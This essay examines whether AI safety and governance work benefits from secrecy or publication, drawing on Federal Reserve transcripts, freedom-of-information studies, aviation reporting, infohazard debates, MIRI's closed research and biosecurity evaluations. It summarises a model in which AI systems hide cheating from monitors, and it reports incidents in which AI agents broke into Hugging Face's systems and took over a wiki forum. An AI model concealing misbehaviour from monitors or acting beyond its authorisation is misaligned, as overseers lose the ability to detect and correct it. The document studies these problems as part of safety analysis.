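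Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said the restrictions on staff contact went too far. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She valued interviews because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed. Apollo's assessors must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who contacts them but is not on an approved list, which could deter someone with a complaint about management. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

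One assessor, Goodfire, is a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. The work may well make the models safer, but it doesn't amount to a fourth independent check on OpenAI's claims.

### Confidential reports to regulators

Companies chose to accept these assessors and could decline to renew the arrangements. A regulator can demand information that a company would rather not share, usually in return for keeping it confidential.

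Under the European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, signatories that develop the most capable models send the European Commission's AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks. They publish summaries only when, and as far as, this is necessary to assess or reduce those risks, and may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. The EU's AI Act separately requires officials to protect the trade secrets they receive. The AI Office can therefore read much more than the public can, but outside experts can't point out errors in a report that only the AI Office has seen.

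California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes more of the record public. As signed, it requires developers to publish documents but lets them redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. This account resembles a redaction statement, but the company writes it, and no independent reviewer has to say whether the missing material mattered.

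The Act also creates confidential channels. The largest developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, a subject on which Transluce can publish nothing from its work at OpenAI. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the same office, normally within 15 days. Neither the summaries nor the incident reports are open to requests under California's public records law. The office may pass incident reports to the state legislature, so lawmakers can receive some confidential safety information without relying on a company's goodwill. From 2027 the office must also publish an annual report that combines and anonymizes information about the incidents, so the public won't learn from it which company was responsible for which incident.

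## Do closed doors make people more candid?

Private drafts, closed meetings and confidential reports all rest on the belief that people speak more frankly in private. MIRI's researchers said they thought more freely behind closed doors, but they were describing only their own habits. Advocates of publishing by default expect publicity to help instead, because people have a reason to check what they write when they know strangers will read it.

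We can measure candour by counting how often people voice dissent, state doubts or report errors, but the count can mislead without some evidence of what people privately thought. Suppose ten people at a meeting think a plan is bad and five of them say so. At the next meeting, only four think it is bad, and all four say so. Dissent has fallen from five to four, but the share of critics who spoke has doubled.

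### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve, whose Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates. Staff had taped the committee's meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that typed transcripts had survived. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and later extended the policy to new ones. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they thought their words were secret with what they said once they expected the public to read them.

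Meade (2005), in *The FOMC*, read the transcripts for 1989 to 1997 and recorded whether each member agreed with the interest rate Greenspan proposed. Voting members disagreed aloud 11.8% of the time but dissented in only 7.5% of the official votes. (The original article put the first figure at 28%, and Meade corrected it after two other economists pointed out the error.) Fear of publicity may not explain the whole gap. A member with a small objection might state it and still vote with the chairman, who had to defend the decision before Congress.

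*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) used these records to test whether members who care about their careers dissent less when outsiders can read the debate. It found that members became more reluctant to dissent after 1993, although those without a vote became more likely to disagree.

Swank, Swank and Visser (2006), in *Transparency and Pre-meetings*, counted dissents by voting members in Meade's data, leaving out 1993 itself.

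| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings | 32 | 32 |
| Opinions recorded | 325 | 320 |
| Disagreements voiced | 48 | 27 |
| Disagreements voiced by governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| Dissenting votes by governors | 16 | 2 |

The share of opinions that voiced disagreement fell from about 15% to about 8%. Easier decisions could also explain this drop, but Swank and colleagues found no sign that decisions had become easier. The Fed changed its main interest rate ten times in the later period, compared with five in the earlier one, and it departed more often from the direction it had signalled at the previous meeting.

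Governors' disagreements fell by 71% and bank presidents' by 29%. Swank and colleagues suggest that the governors had moved their arguments to informal meetings beforehand, as Greenspan had predicted. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, recalled that the governors' Monday meeting, which the presidents did not attend, involved a much truer exchange of ideas than the committee's formal session the next day. Calomiris (2020) likewise argues that members settle potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting, and reports that presidents cast 72 of the 76 dissenting votes between 1994 and 2013.

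If this is right, the governors still made their arguments, but publication made those arguments harder for both the public and the presidents to hear. Meyer joined too late to say whether such conversations were rarer before 1993, so there is less evidence for this part of the explanation than for the fall in dissent.

### Less debate, more preparation

Dissent is only one sign of how people deliberate. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) used software to measure what members talked about, how many questions they asked and how many numbers they quoted. It analysed two parts of each meeting separately. Members first gave prepared assessments of the economy, then debated policy in response to Greenspan's proposal.

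In the policy debate, the average member spoke 30% more words after the change but asked 29% fewer questions. Something else might have caused this, such as a change in the economy, so Hansen and colleagues also compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. A newcomer has more of a reputation to build, so publication should affect her more. They estimated

y = a + b + ηE + φ(T × E) + error,

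where y is a measure of one member's speech at one meeting. The term a allows for that member's usual habits and b for anything unusual about the meeting. E is the member's years of experience in the Federal Reserve, and T is 1 after the change and 0 before it. The value of φ shows how far publication altered the effect of experience. For questions in the policy debate it was 0.026, so a member with 20 fewer years of experience cut back by about half a question per meeting more than a veteran did.

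| Change among newcomers, relative to colleagues with 20 more years' experience | Prepared assessments | Policy debate |
|---|---|---|
| Figures quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |
| Separate statements | No clear change | −34% |
| Range of topics | Broader | Narrower |

Newcomers seem to have prepared more thoroughly and debated less. Hansen and colleagues also estimated that newcomers became about 3 percentage points less likely than veterans to dissent in the policy debate. That is a substantial change, since members voiced dissent only about 15% of the time. But it is the least secure of these results, because they inferred the probability of dissent from the topics members discussed. When they used Meade's direct record of dissent instead, the difference was not statistically significant.

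To compare the gain in preparation with the loss of debate, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what colleagues discussed later. By this measure, newcomers gained influence over other members, including Greenspan, and Hansen and colleagues concluded that better preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. But the measure doesn't show whether the newcomers were right, since a committee can take up a well-prepared point that turns out to be wrong.

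Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, tried to estimate the accuracy of 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008. They too found less disagreement after 1993, especially among governors. But they estimated that publication made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall, though less likely to do so in booms. Members who wanted to look competent and unbiased suppressed their habitual preference for higher or lower rates, and this improved their recommendations more than conformity harmed them. On this account, some of the lost dissent had reflected bias. The conclusion depends on a model that infers the right policy at each meeting, because nobody can observe it directly.

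Other researchers doubt that publication mattered so much. *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (Gardner and Woolley, 2017) examined transcripts from 1978 to 2007 and found that leadership affected deliberation more than transparency did. *How the Fed Makes Decisions* (University of Texas at Austin, 2025) describes evidence that the final decision follows the chair's preference almost one for one. A workshop on AI policy usually has no one with comparable power, so its participants may have less reason to conform.

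The Fed also published full transcripts that named each speaker. People might be less inhibited by a summary without names, or more inhibited by a transcript released the next morning. We can't tell from the Fed evidence how much of the loss of debate an AI workshop would avoid under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants share what was said but not who said it.

### Freedom of information in the British civil service

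In 2005, Britain's Freedom of Information Act gave the public a right to request government documents, with exemptions for some policy advice. Critics predicted a "chilling effect", in which officials would stop giving frank advice for fear of seeing it in a newspaper.

Hazell, Worthy and Glover, who studied the law in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government*, called the chilling effect a myth, as Rosenbaum (2010) reported. Robert Hazell later divided the claim into three parts: less thorough advice from officials, less frank discussion among ministers, and poorer official records. According to the UK Government's *Note of mtg between Lord Burns and Prof Hazell* (2015), his team had asked about the effect in 100 interviews for the central government study and 20 more for a later project. Ministers strongly believed the effect was real.

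Kingsley Napley's *The chilling effect of the Freedom of Information Act 2000* recounts that when a parliamentary committee reviewed the Act in 2012, Hazell's research unit told it that the quality of advice had not suffered, but that written records might sometimes be less full and frank than the advice itself. The committee remained unsure how large the effect was and left the existing protections in place. Researchers looking back in Civil Service World's *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20* found no sign of a chilling effect on officials, and thought the law had, if anything, made them take record-keeping more seriously.

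This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the Fed, because nobody has transcripts of British officials advising ministers before and after 2005. The interviewees also had reasons to shade their answers. Civil servants have a duty to advise frankly, so an official who admitted to softening her advice would be confessing to a failure at work. Ministers who disliked the Act had reason to complain about it. The Act was also a milder test of publicity than full transcripts, because its exemptions let officials expect much of their advice to stay private.

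Warnings about a chilling effect may help to create one. A witness quoted in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016 transcript* (2016) suggested that a junior official might avoid writing something down because senior figures had complained about the law, even though the law itself gave her no reason to avoid it.

The possible damage to records is easy to underestimate in AI governance. An official who gives the same frank advice by telephone instead of in writing is just as candid, but her successor will find no record of it. Similarly, if an AI institute promised to publish its internal memos, its staff might write fewer of them.

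### Franker reasons and better reasons

People can be frank and still argue badly. In "Behind Closed Doors" (2004), the political theorist Simone Chambers distinguished between whether the reasons people give in a debate survive questioning and whether they appeal to everyone the decision affects. Secrecy tends to help with questioning, because people can concede a point or change their minds without embarrassment. But it lets them rely on interests that only the people in the room share. Publicity forces speakers to address a wider audience, though they may do so with flattery and slogans.

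Suppose an AI company's lobbyist tells a closed meeting that a six-month testing rule would make the company lose its lead. She may be candid, but if everyone present works for an AI company, nobody will ask why the public should care. At an open hearing, she would have to explain how the rule would hurt other people. She might find a better argument or just say that the rule would "kill innovation".

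The effect of a closed meeting therefore depends partly on who is invited. A private discussion that includes a consumer advocate and a rival company's engineer could raise many of the hard questions a public hearing would, without an audience to perform for. Private drafts have the same advantage only when authors choose readers who are likely to disagree with them.

In *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, Pitseys studied Belgium's negotiations over constitutional reform in 2010 and 2011. He accepts that publicity can encourage rhetoric and conformity, but argues that the ideal of reasoned public debate still justifies it. Citizens may be entitled to hear the reasons for a decision even if their presence makes the debate somewhat worse. Evidence about candour can't refute this argument, because it concerns what governments owe the public.

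### Protecting people who report errors

The Fed published its members' names along with what they said. Aviation safety shows what can happen when an institution publishes what people report but keeps their names confidential.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had descended too early after misunderstanding their clearance to land. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA pilots.

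The US government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report errors and near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes many of the reports in a searchable public database. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

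Without such protection, punishment can discourage reporting. Suppose an engineer expects a penalty of 10 if her employer learns of a mistake, and thinks there is a 20% chance it will find out if she says nothing. Her expected penalty is 10 if she reports the mistake and 2 if she stays silent. Doubling the penalty makes her even less likely to report, because the difference grows from 8 to 16. If reporters are immune, she faces no penalty for reporting, while her expected penalty for silence is still 2 under the original penalty.

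Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, found a similar problem when developers penalise AI systems for misbehaviour. In his model, a monitor detects open cheating with probability d₁ and concealed cheating with a lower probability d₂, and each detected cheat forfeits a reward of 1. If concealment costs c, then concealed cheating pays better than open cheating whenever

d₁ − d₂ > c.

With detection rates of 90% and 40% and a concealment cost of 0.1, the system does better by hiding, and a larger fine increases that advantage. Rewarding the system for honestly reporting that it can't do a task can make hiding less attractive, much as immunity does for the engineer.

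Hochberg modeled the training of software and did not test whether staff or companies behave the same way. The paper addresses AI incidents more directly when it recommends that developers report them, along with near misses, to an independent body. Each report would state how long the developer took to detect the problem, what it changed, and whether an independent monitor confirmed the fix, but would omit details that a model could use to evade detection. Hochberg notes that existing reporting duties cover defined classes of serious incident and may leave out near misses.

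Relying on companies to volunteer information has left gaps. Hochberg recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face announced the attack. In another case, OpenAI's leaders reportedly knew for weeks that its agents had taken over a German wiki forum before the press revealed it.

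Aviation's reporting method would be harder to use in AI. Thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft, so an anonymous report could come from any of them, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI. A report that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face would identify the company almost immediately. Protecting AI companies might therefore depend more on immunity from penalties than on anonymity, and regulators would then need another way to punish negligence. Individual employees would be easier to keep anonymous, since a large developer has thousands of them.

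### Saying less in public

Some critics within AI safety argue that people who can express their real fears to friends and colleagues in private feel less pressure to express them in public.

In "Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy" (2023), Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture argued that some people in the field who privately thought the race to build AGI should stop were hiding this view and publicly supporting much milder policies to seem reasonable to officials and AI companies. They thought this made it harder for everyone else to coordinate on stopping.

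The problem they describe is a failure of common knowledge. Suppose 12 of 20 policy advisers privately favour a pause in AI development, but each expects the others to think it extreme, so all 20 publicly recommend reporting requirements. A legislator who consults them will conclude that no expert supports a pause. Each of the 12 may confide in a friend or two without learning that most of the 20 agree with them.

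In "A case for courage" (2025), Nate Soares made a related argument that listeners take their cue from how a speaker presents the danger, so someone who sounds embarrassed to mention extinction teaches them that the idea is embarrassing. Soares described a dinner with an elected official where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest of them suggested that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they had much bigger worries, including superintelligence wiping out humanity.

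This dinner was private, but that was not enough to make the guests candid. They were still performing for someone whose opinion mattered to them, as Wei Dai had felt when commenting on shared drafts in front of strangers. Soares's argument is also compatible with MIRI's secrecy about its research, because a technical result might help someone build a dangerous system, while knowing that a researcher believes such systems are dangerous would not.

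There are good replies to these accusations. An adviser who recommends reporting requirements isn't lying if she thinks they would help, and she doesn't have to volunteer her estimate of extinction risk at a hearing about something else. She may also be willing to mention an estimate over lunch but too unsure of it to state it in public, where more care is required. And she may be right about how her audience would react. The reaction of one official who was already worried doesn't show that a more sceptical one would have kept listening, and Soares chose which dinner to describe.

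These replies justify silence better than they justify a misleading answer. If a legislator asks the adviser directly whether she thinks development should stop, an evasive answer leaves the legislator worse informed than if they had never met. A middle option is to leave things out but disclose the omission, as METR did with some unflattering claims about companies.

Neither essay measured how often people's private and public answers differ. To do so, a researcher would need both kinds of answer from the same people to the same question.

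### A study of AI meetings

Before each session, an organiser of closed meetings could collect participants' sealed answers to specific questions, such as the probability that an AI system will cause a given kind of harm by 2030, or whether a named company's safety argument is adequate. The organiser would then randomly assign each session to one of three rules: off the record, a published summary without names, or a full transcript with names after one year. Participants would have to know the rule before they spoke.

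Researchers would compare each participant's sealed answer with what she said in the room, and count the doubts and errors she volunteered. They would also need to ask about conversations before and after the session, because the Fed's experience suggests that an argument missing from the transcript may have happened the day before. A year later, they could compare the sealed answers with what participants had said in public.

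To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in voiced dissent from 15% to 8%, roughly the change at the Fed, the study would need about 325 opinions under each rule, or 16 sessions of 20 people. People in the same session influence one another, so it might need twice that. A single institute would struggle to hold almost a hundred sessions, but several could share the work if they agreed on the questions.

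Some of the questions should have answers that will become known later. Researchers could then score the groups' final forecasts as well as their frankness, and see whether the rule that produced the most dissent also produced the most accurate beliefs.

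## How often is withheld material dangerous?

Privacy would be worth having wherever publication could cause serious harm, even if it did not make people more candid. Nobody knows how much private AI analysis is too dangerous to publish, because only the people withholding the documents could count the dangerous ones.

Reviewers can judge most documents correctly and still withhold mainly harmless ones. Suppose an institute produces 1,000 documents, 20 of them dangerous. Its reviewers recognise 90% of the dangerous ones but wrongly flag 20% of the harmless ones. They withhold 18 dangerous documents and 196 harmless ones, so only about 8% of the withheld material is dangerous. If they wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless ones, the share would rise to 27%. Either policy could be right if a single leak would do enough damage, but an outsider shouldn't conclude that a document is probably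 dangerous because it was withheld.

### Recipes, insights and strategy

The case for secrecy is strongest for instructions that someone could follow to cause harm, such as a laboratory protocol for a pathogen or working code that breaks into a common program. The danger lies in details that most readers don't need, and an expert can often check whether the instructions would work. The danger may also be temporary. Attack code loses most of its value once users have installed a fix, though a pathogen protocol could stay dangerous for decades.

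MIRI worried about insights that might help developers build more powerful AI, and these are much harder to judge. Beren (2023), in *Strong Infohazard Norms Lead To Predictable Failure Modes*, proposed that people should call such an insight hazardous only if they have strong evidence that it meets four conditions. It must work on real systems at scale, be largely unknown in the field, have no particular value for safety, and advance AI more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

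These tests would make some ideas look safe when they deserve caution. An early rocket component would not have made any aeroplane faster, and a piece of a future approach to AI might similarly do nothing impressive until the other pieces exist. Testing an idea at scale can also mean building what its inventor is worried about.

People who disagree about this hazard often disagree about how science advances. Commenters on *The problem with infohazards as a concept*, a post sharing Beren's essay, argued about Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in the 1940s. One thought nobody else had been close to Shannon's central results. Another replied that Shannon was among the first to face the problem, and that someone else would soon have solved it. A third pointed out that deep learning had succeeded largely through more computing power and data, with theory lagging behind. One leaked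 memo could bring dangerous systems years closer if AI progress depends on a few compact ideas, but hardly any memo could do so if progress depends on thousands of people applying known methods with bigger computers.

Dario Amodei's "Big Blob of Compute" document contained a compact idea of this sort, but Rich Sutton published much the same idea within about two years, so secrecy could not have kept it from other developers for long.

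Most memos, briefings and closed meetings in AI governance are about strategy or policy, and the argument that disclosing them would be dangerous is usually weak. A recommendation that a foundation train more government staff, for example, would not help anyone build a weapon. But a study of how a country might hide a data centre from inspectors would help a country that wanted to do so, and a memo arguing that the first nation to build AGI will dominate the others might encourage a race. More often, the author wants to protect a source or keep a plan from opponents. Those can be good reasons, but the need to hide a plan usually passes once the funder has made the grant or the legislature has voted.

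### How well insiders judge the danger

Beren entered the field believing in secrecy but turned against it after seeing it in practice. When Beren learned the details of ideas that people had called extremely hazardous, machine learning researchers had often published them years before, with mixed results. Beren thinks such mistakes persist because secrecy removes the feedback that would correct them. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to pursue has little reason to spend days searching the literature for it, cannot ask strangers whether it works, and may gain status from having it. Academics also rarely publish failures, so an idea that looks new may be one that several doctoral students tried and abandoned.

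This evidence is itself biased, because Beren could judge only the ideas that people eventually revealed, and they would have been more willing to reveal the ones they had stopped worrying about. They might never have told Beren about the dangerous ones. Beren accepts that some ideas are dangerous, and would not want anyone to share a technique that made training a hundred times faster.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (Kwa, 2023) describes a small MIRI team's year of work, from September 2022, on how very capable AI systems might reason. Nate Soares loosely supervised the team. Its members feared that his way of thinking would help with building AI as well as aligning it, and that it would spread through other alignment researchers to OpenAI, so they would not pass on his ideas without his approval. But the purpose of the project was to learn to think as he did, and they could seldom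 tell which ideas were his and which were their own. Sharing anything would have required a long conversation about where it came from, which discouraged them from sharing at all.

Kwa later thought the team had been too cautious. When they finally talked to another alignment researcher, he pointed out enough problems that Kwa would have left earlier if he had heard them sooner. A colleague who joined in May 2023 had a much better experience and learned more in six months than ever before. In the comments on *Thomas Kwa’s MIRI research experience*, Soares added that his agreement had let one team member, Vivek Hebbar, decide what to share, though he had perhaps not made this clear to the others. The team may therefore have followed a stricter rule than he intended.

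Kwa also made a rough estimate of the danger. He gave a 15% chance that the way of thinking was useful for building more powerful AI. If it was, he thought it had a 15% chance of spreading if the team was careful, and a 50% chance if they talked to many people without publishing. Multiplying these gives a risk of roughly 2.5% to 7.5%. Earlier he would have put the chance of usefulness at 45%, which made the risk about 7% to 22.5%. He lowered his estimate because a year of work had produced little, which the team could not have known at the start.

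Even when the probability of harm is low, the decision to share depends on how large the harm could be. If sharing brings a certain benefit of 1 and has a 5% chance of causing harm H, it is worthwhile only when 0.05 × H is less than 1, so H must be below 20. People who agree on the 5% can still disagree about whether the harm would be 10 times the benefit or 1,000 times. Soares said he could take seriously the possibility that some of his ideas were dangerous without being confident that any particular one would work.

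Leaders of the AI company Conjecture accused others in the field of hiding their real fears. The company's internal policy on information hazards acknowledged the same difficulty: it is usually unclear beforehand which secrets would do little damage if they got out and which would do a great deal.

### When ten people hold the same document

The errors add up when several people can act on their own judgement. Suppose ten people hold a harmful document, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The document stays private only if all ten judge correctly, so it leaks with probability

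1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

This is the unilateralist's curse, and the reverse can also happen. Suppose the document is useful, any of the ten can veto its publication, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that the group withholds it by mistake is again 40%. In both cases, the group errs this often because one person can decide for everyone, even though each member is right 95% of the time.

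A shared rule can require a certain number of approvals instead.

| Approvals needed, out of ten | Chance of releasing a harmful document | Chance of withholding a useful one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (anyone can release) | 40% | Almost zero |
| 2 | 9% | Almost zero |
| 6 (a majority) | About 3 in a million | About 6 in 100,000 |
| 9 | Almost zero | 9% |
| 10 (anyone can veto) | Almost zero | 40% |

Requiring two approvals instead of one prevents more than three-quarters of the leaks, and a majority vote almost eliminates both kinds of mistake. These results assume that the ten people make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same flawed analysis and always go wrong together, every figure in the table becomes 5%, and a majority vote is no better than asking one person. Real groups fall somewhere in between, and people who share friends, funders and reading lists are probably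 closer to the second case than they think. An outside reviewer is valuable mainly because she is likely to make different mistakes.

Wrongly withholding a document is easier to correct than wrongly publishing one. A group can publish next year what it withheld this year, but it can't take back a recipe once it is out. This justifies requiring more than a bare majority to publish a recipe, but it hardly justifies giving everyone a veto over a policy memo, especially since a wrongly withheld document tends to stay withheld unless somebody has set a date to review it.

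A rule also has to bind everyone who holds the document, because a single person who ignores it can still release the material. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* (2019) notes that biotechnology and computer security have established procedures for restricting potentially harmful results, while AI researchers still had to work out who should take part in such decisions. Navaie warns that an exception for information hazards could become a cover for "selective opacity" unless someone other than the author applies it. The committee he proposes includes the lead researcher, who knows the work best but also has the most to gain from the decision. For the most consequential claims, he would require a permanent body that keeps minutes, like the ethics boards that approve medical experiments.

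A committee that considers only security may still withhold too much, because openness also benefits people outside the committee. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), which examines whether publishing AI research reduces misuse, points out that openness lets outsiders see which projects a laboratory is running, and that they need this information to hold it responsible for safety.

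### Overclassification in government

Governments have been deciding what to keep secret for much longer. In 1997 a US commission chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan reported that officials disagreed widely about how much classification was necessary. Rodney McDaniel, a former executive secretary of the National Security Council, estimated that only 10% of it protected legitimate secrets. But the Defense Department's inspector general had concluded in 1995 that needless classification did not explain how much secret material the department held.

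Later testimony was closer to McDaniel's view. At a congressional hearing in August 2004, Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, accepted that the government might be overclassifying about half of its secret information. William Leonard, who oversaw the classification system, thought the share was probably higher. Both were experienced officials speaking against their own institutions' interests, but their estimates were impressions that neither had checked against a random sample of documents. A document can also count as overclassified if it deserved a lower level of secrecy but still should not have been public.

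Officials have good reason to err on the side of secrecy. An official who releases a real secret may lose her job or go to prison, but she will probably face no consequences for marking a harmless memo "secret". If the first mistake is 1,000 times as bad for her as the second, she will classify any document that she thinks has more than about a 0.1% chance of being sensitive. Officials can also use classification to hide an embarrassing decision or keep a rival department out of an argument.

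An employee of an AI company is in a similar position. She could be fired for publishing something valuable, but nobody is likely to punish her for withholding a harmless result. The government figures are a poor guide to university researchers, who have a stronger motive to publish, and to a small institute that withholds three documents a year after long discussion.

Excessive secrecy can make real secrets harder to protect. Conjecture notes in its policy that one secret is easier to keep than a hundred, and recommends restricting whole projects instead of individual insights. Staff who see harmless documents marked as dangerous may also stop taking the label seriously.

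An organisation could estimate how often it withholds documents in error by choosing 100 withheld documents at random each year and asking people who had no part in the original decisions to judge whether each one is dangerous. If they found 5 dangerous documents, the share of all its withheld documents that are dangerous would probably be between about 2% and 11%. The organisation could publish that figure without describing any of the documents.

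### What followed from MIRI's policy

In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its results private, which gives a rare chance to follow such a policy over several years. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Soares expected secrecy to make the research significantly faster on balance. A year later MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results.

In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, Soares wrote that the private research he had been most excited about had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. The project had sought a new foundation for AI that people could align, one that didn't rely on the methods behind modern machine learning. One reason for stopping was that progress was too slow, and Soares didn't know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject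 or the underlying theory.

This does not prove that secrecy caused the failure. The project was a long shot, and MIRI's leaders were just as pessimistic about most of other groups' published alignment research. MIRI also recognised the failure without help from the public. Its researchers said that living and working together in quieter places during the pandemic had shortened their feedback cycles, and that the largest resulting change was the decision to abandon the programme. Outsiders might have found the flaw sooner, but secrecy prevented anyone from testing this. MIRI described the general aim of the work but not the failed attempts, so another group with the same idea would have had to repeat them.

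The failure also does not show that the withheld material was harmless, because research can fail to make AI safer and still contain something that would make it more powerful. When MIRI adopted the policy, Jack Clark of OpenAI hoped it would at least produce data on the consequences. The only data from the main project are a paragraph or two of self-assessment.

In the meantime, donors had little evidence for judging MIRI's private research. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and listed about $6.4 million in support that year, including $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy. It published some research, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but warned that this work was not representative of its research as a whole. Donors who admired the public papers therefore had no good reason to think the private work was equally strong.

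A cautious donor could divide the value of an organisation's public work by its whole budget, treating private research as overhead. This protects her from an organisation that uses secrecy to hide idleness, but it undervalues one whose best work is too dangerous to publish. A large funder may be able to ask for a confidential briefing, but someone giving $500 usually can't.

In early 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. In 2018 it had left such outreach to other groups. By 2024 it had lost hope that anyone would solve the technical problem in time, and the public and politicians had responded better than it expected to warnings about extinction. Its main aim became an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more capable than people. The announcement did not renounce secrecy about research.

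In 2025 a prospective donor asked MIRI for a list of its outputs and budgets over several years. The donor suggested that for projects too dangerous to describe, MIRI could still give the hours spent, the general type of project and whether it was still running. A MIRI employee, speaking personally, replied that MIRI had closed its research for fear of speeding up AI, but that this was not why it published no full lists. The employee said MIRI mainly wanted the freedom to try unusual projects without justifying each one, and accepted that donors who wanted measurable results should give it less. The employee considered the research push of 2020 and 2021 the right bet, although it had produced essentially nothing.

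The reply is one employee's view, but it shows how easily outsiders can misjudge why information is missing. A donor who knew about the 2018 policy could reasonably have assumed that the lists were missing for safety reasons. The lists would have been fairly safe to publish, and would have helped donors more than most of the research could.

### Biological and chemical risk

The hazard is much clearer when AI might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which an AI model outperformed 94% of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Some test results in this field could be close to recipes, because a full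 transcript of a successful test might show a reader what to ask and which answers work.

But policymakers also need those tests to find out how large the danger is. The most direct evidence comes from uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with an AI system and without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Running such a study on real weapons development, or publishing its results, might break national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore often test harmless substitutes, such as making a medicine or growing low-risk bacteria. Governments classify much of the other relevant evidence, particularly on how states use AI.

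Bengio and colleagues report that companies publish the results of their biological and chemical evaluations in varying detail, or withhold them entirely because they are sensitive. It is unclear whether the evaluations overestimate or underestimate the risk, partly because of this uneven disclosure and partly because most tests cover one tool at a time. Early uplift studies found little or no effect, but their samples were small, their participants may not have resembled real attackers, and improvements in AI soon made the results outdated. A more recent study found that AI without the usual safeguards gave substantial help with substitute tasks. A larger study, jointly funded by the Frontier Model Forum, had no reported results by February 2026.

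Withholding could bias this record in either direction. Suppose five companies run the same study. Three find no clear effect and publish, while two find a large effect and keep it private because the report would reveal which steps the model made easier. Readers of the published studies would conclude that AI gives no help. In the other direction, readers may take extra safeguards as proof of danger when a company announced them purely as a precaution. OpenAI announced such safeguards for two models in 2025 without definitive evidence that they were needed.

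Companies could reduce the bias without publishing anything that would help an attacker. They could announce every study before it begins, so outsiders would know how many results were missing. They could then report the number of participants and the size of the effect without the procedures. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting these tests openly. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) considers what companies could tell outside evaluators about their internal tests, from yes-or-no statements to full transcripts, and suggests redacting sensitive details that are not central to the results.

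*BioTIER* (2026) reports that most leading AI companies now run private biosecurity evaluations, but most access policies treat material as either public or private, with little guidance on what verified researchers may see. It also found that most existing tests do not distinguish catastrophic knowledge from ordinary research that someone could misuse. A reviewer who relies on such a test has no good way to tell which results need protection.

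Some of the tools themselves are public. Bengio and colleagues cite a study which found that 23% of the highest-performing biological AI tools had high potential for misuse and that 61.5% of those were fully open source, so about one in seven of the leading tools was both. Another study found that only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards. Withholding an evaluation of a tool that anyone can download may still deny an attacker some useful guidance, but it also leaves defenders and legislators knowing less about the danger.

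## Can claims that rest on private evidence be trusted?

When a company or a government withholds its evidence, outsiders still have to decide how much to believe its conclusions. Intelligence agencies have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI companies. Their analysts use secret sources to write reports for ministers and generals who seldom see the underlying evidence. Researchers have tested how readers respond to such reports and, less often, how accurate the reports are.

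### The secrecy heuristic

People tend to think better of information if someone tells them it is secret. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) named this tendency in *The Secrecy Heuristic* and tested it in three experiments on American foreign policy.

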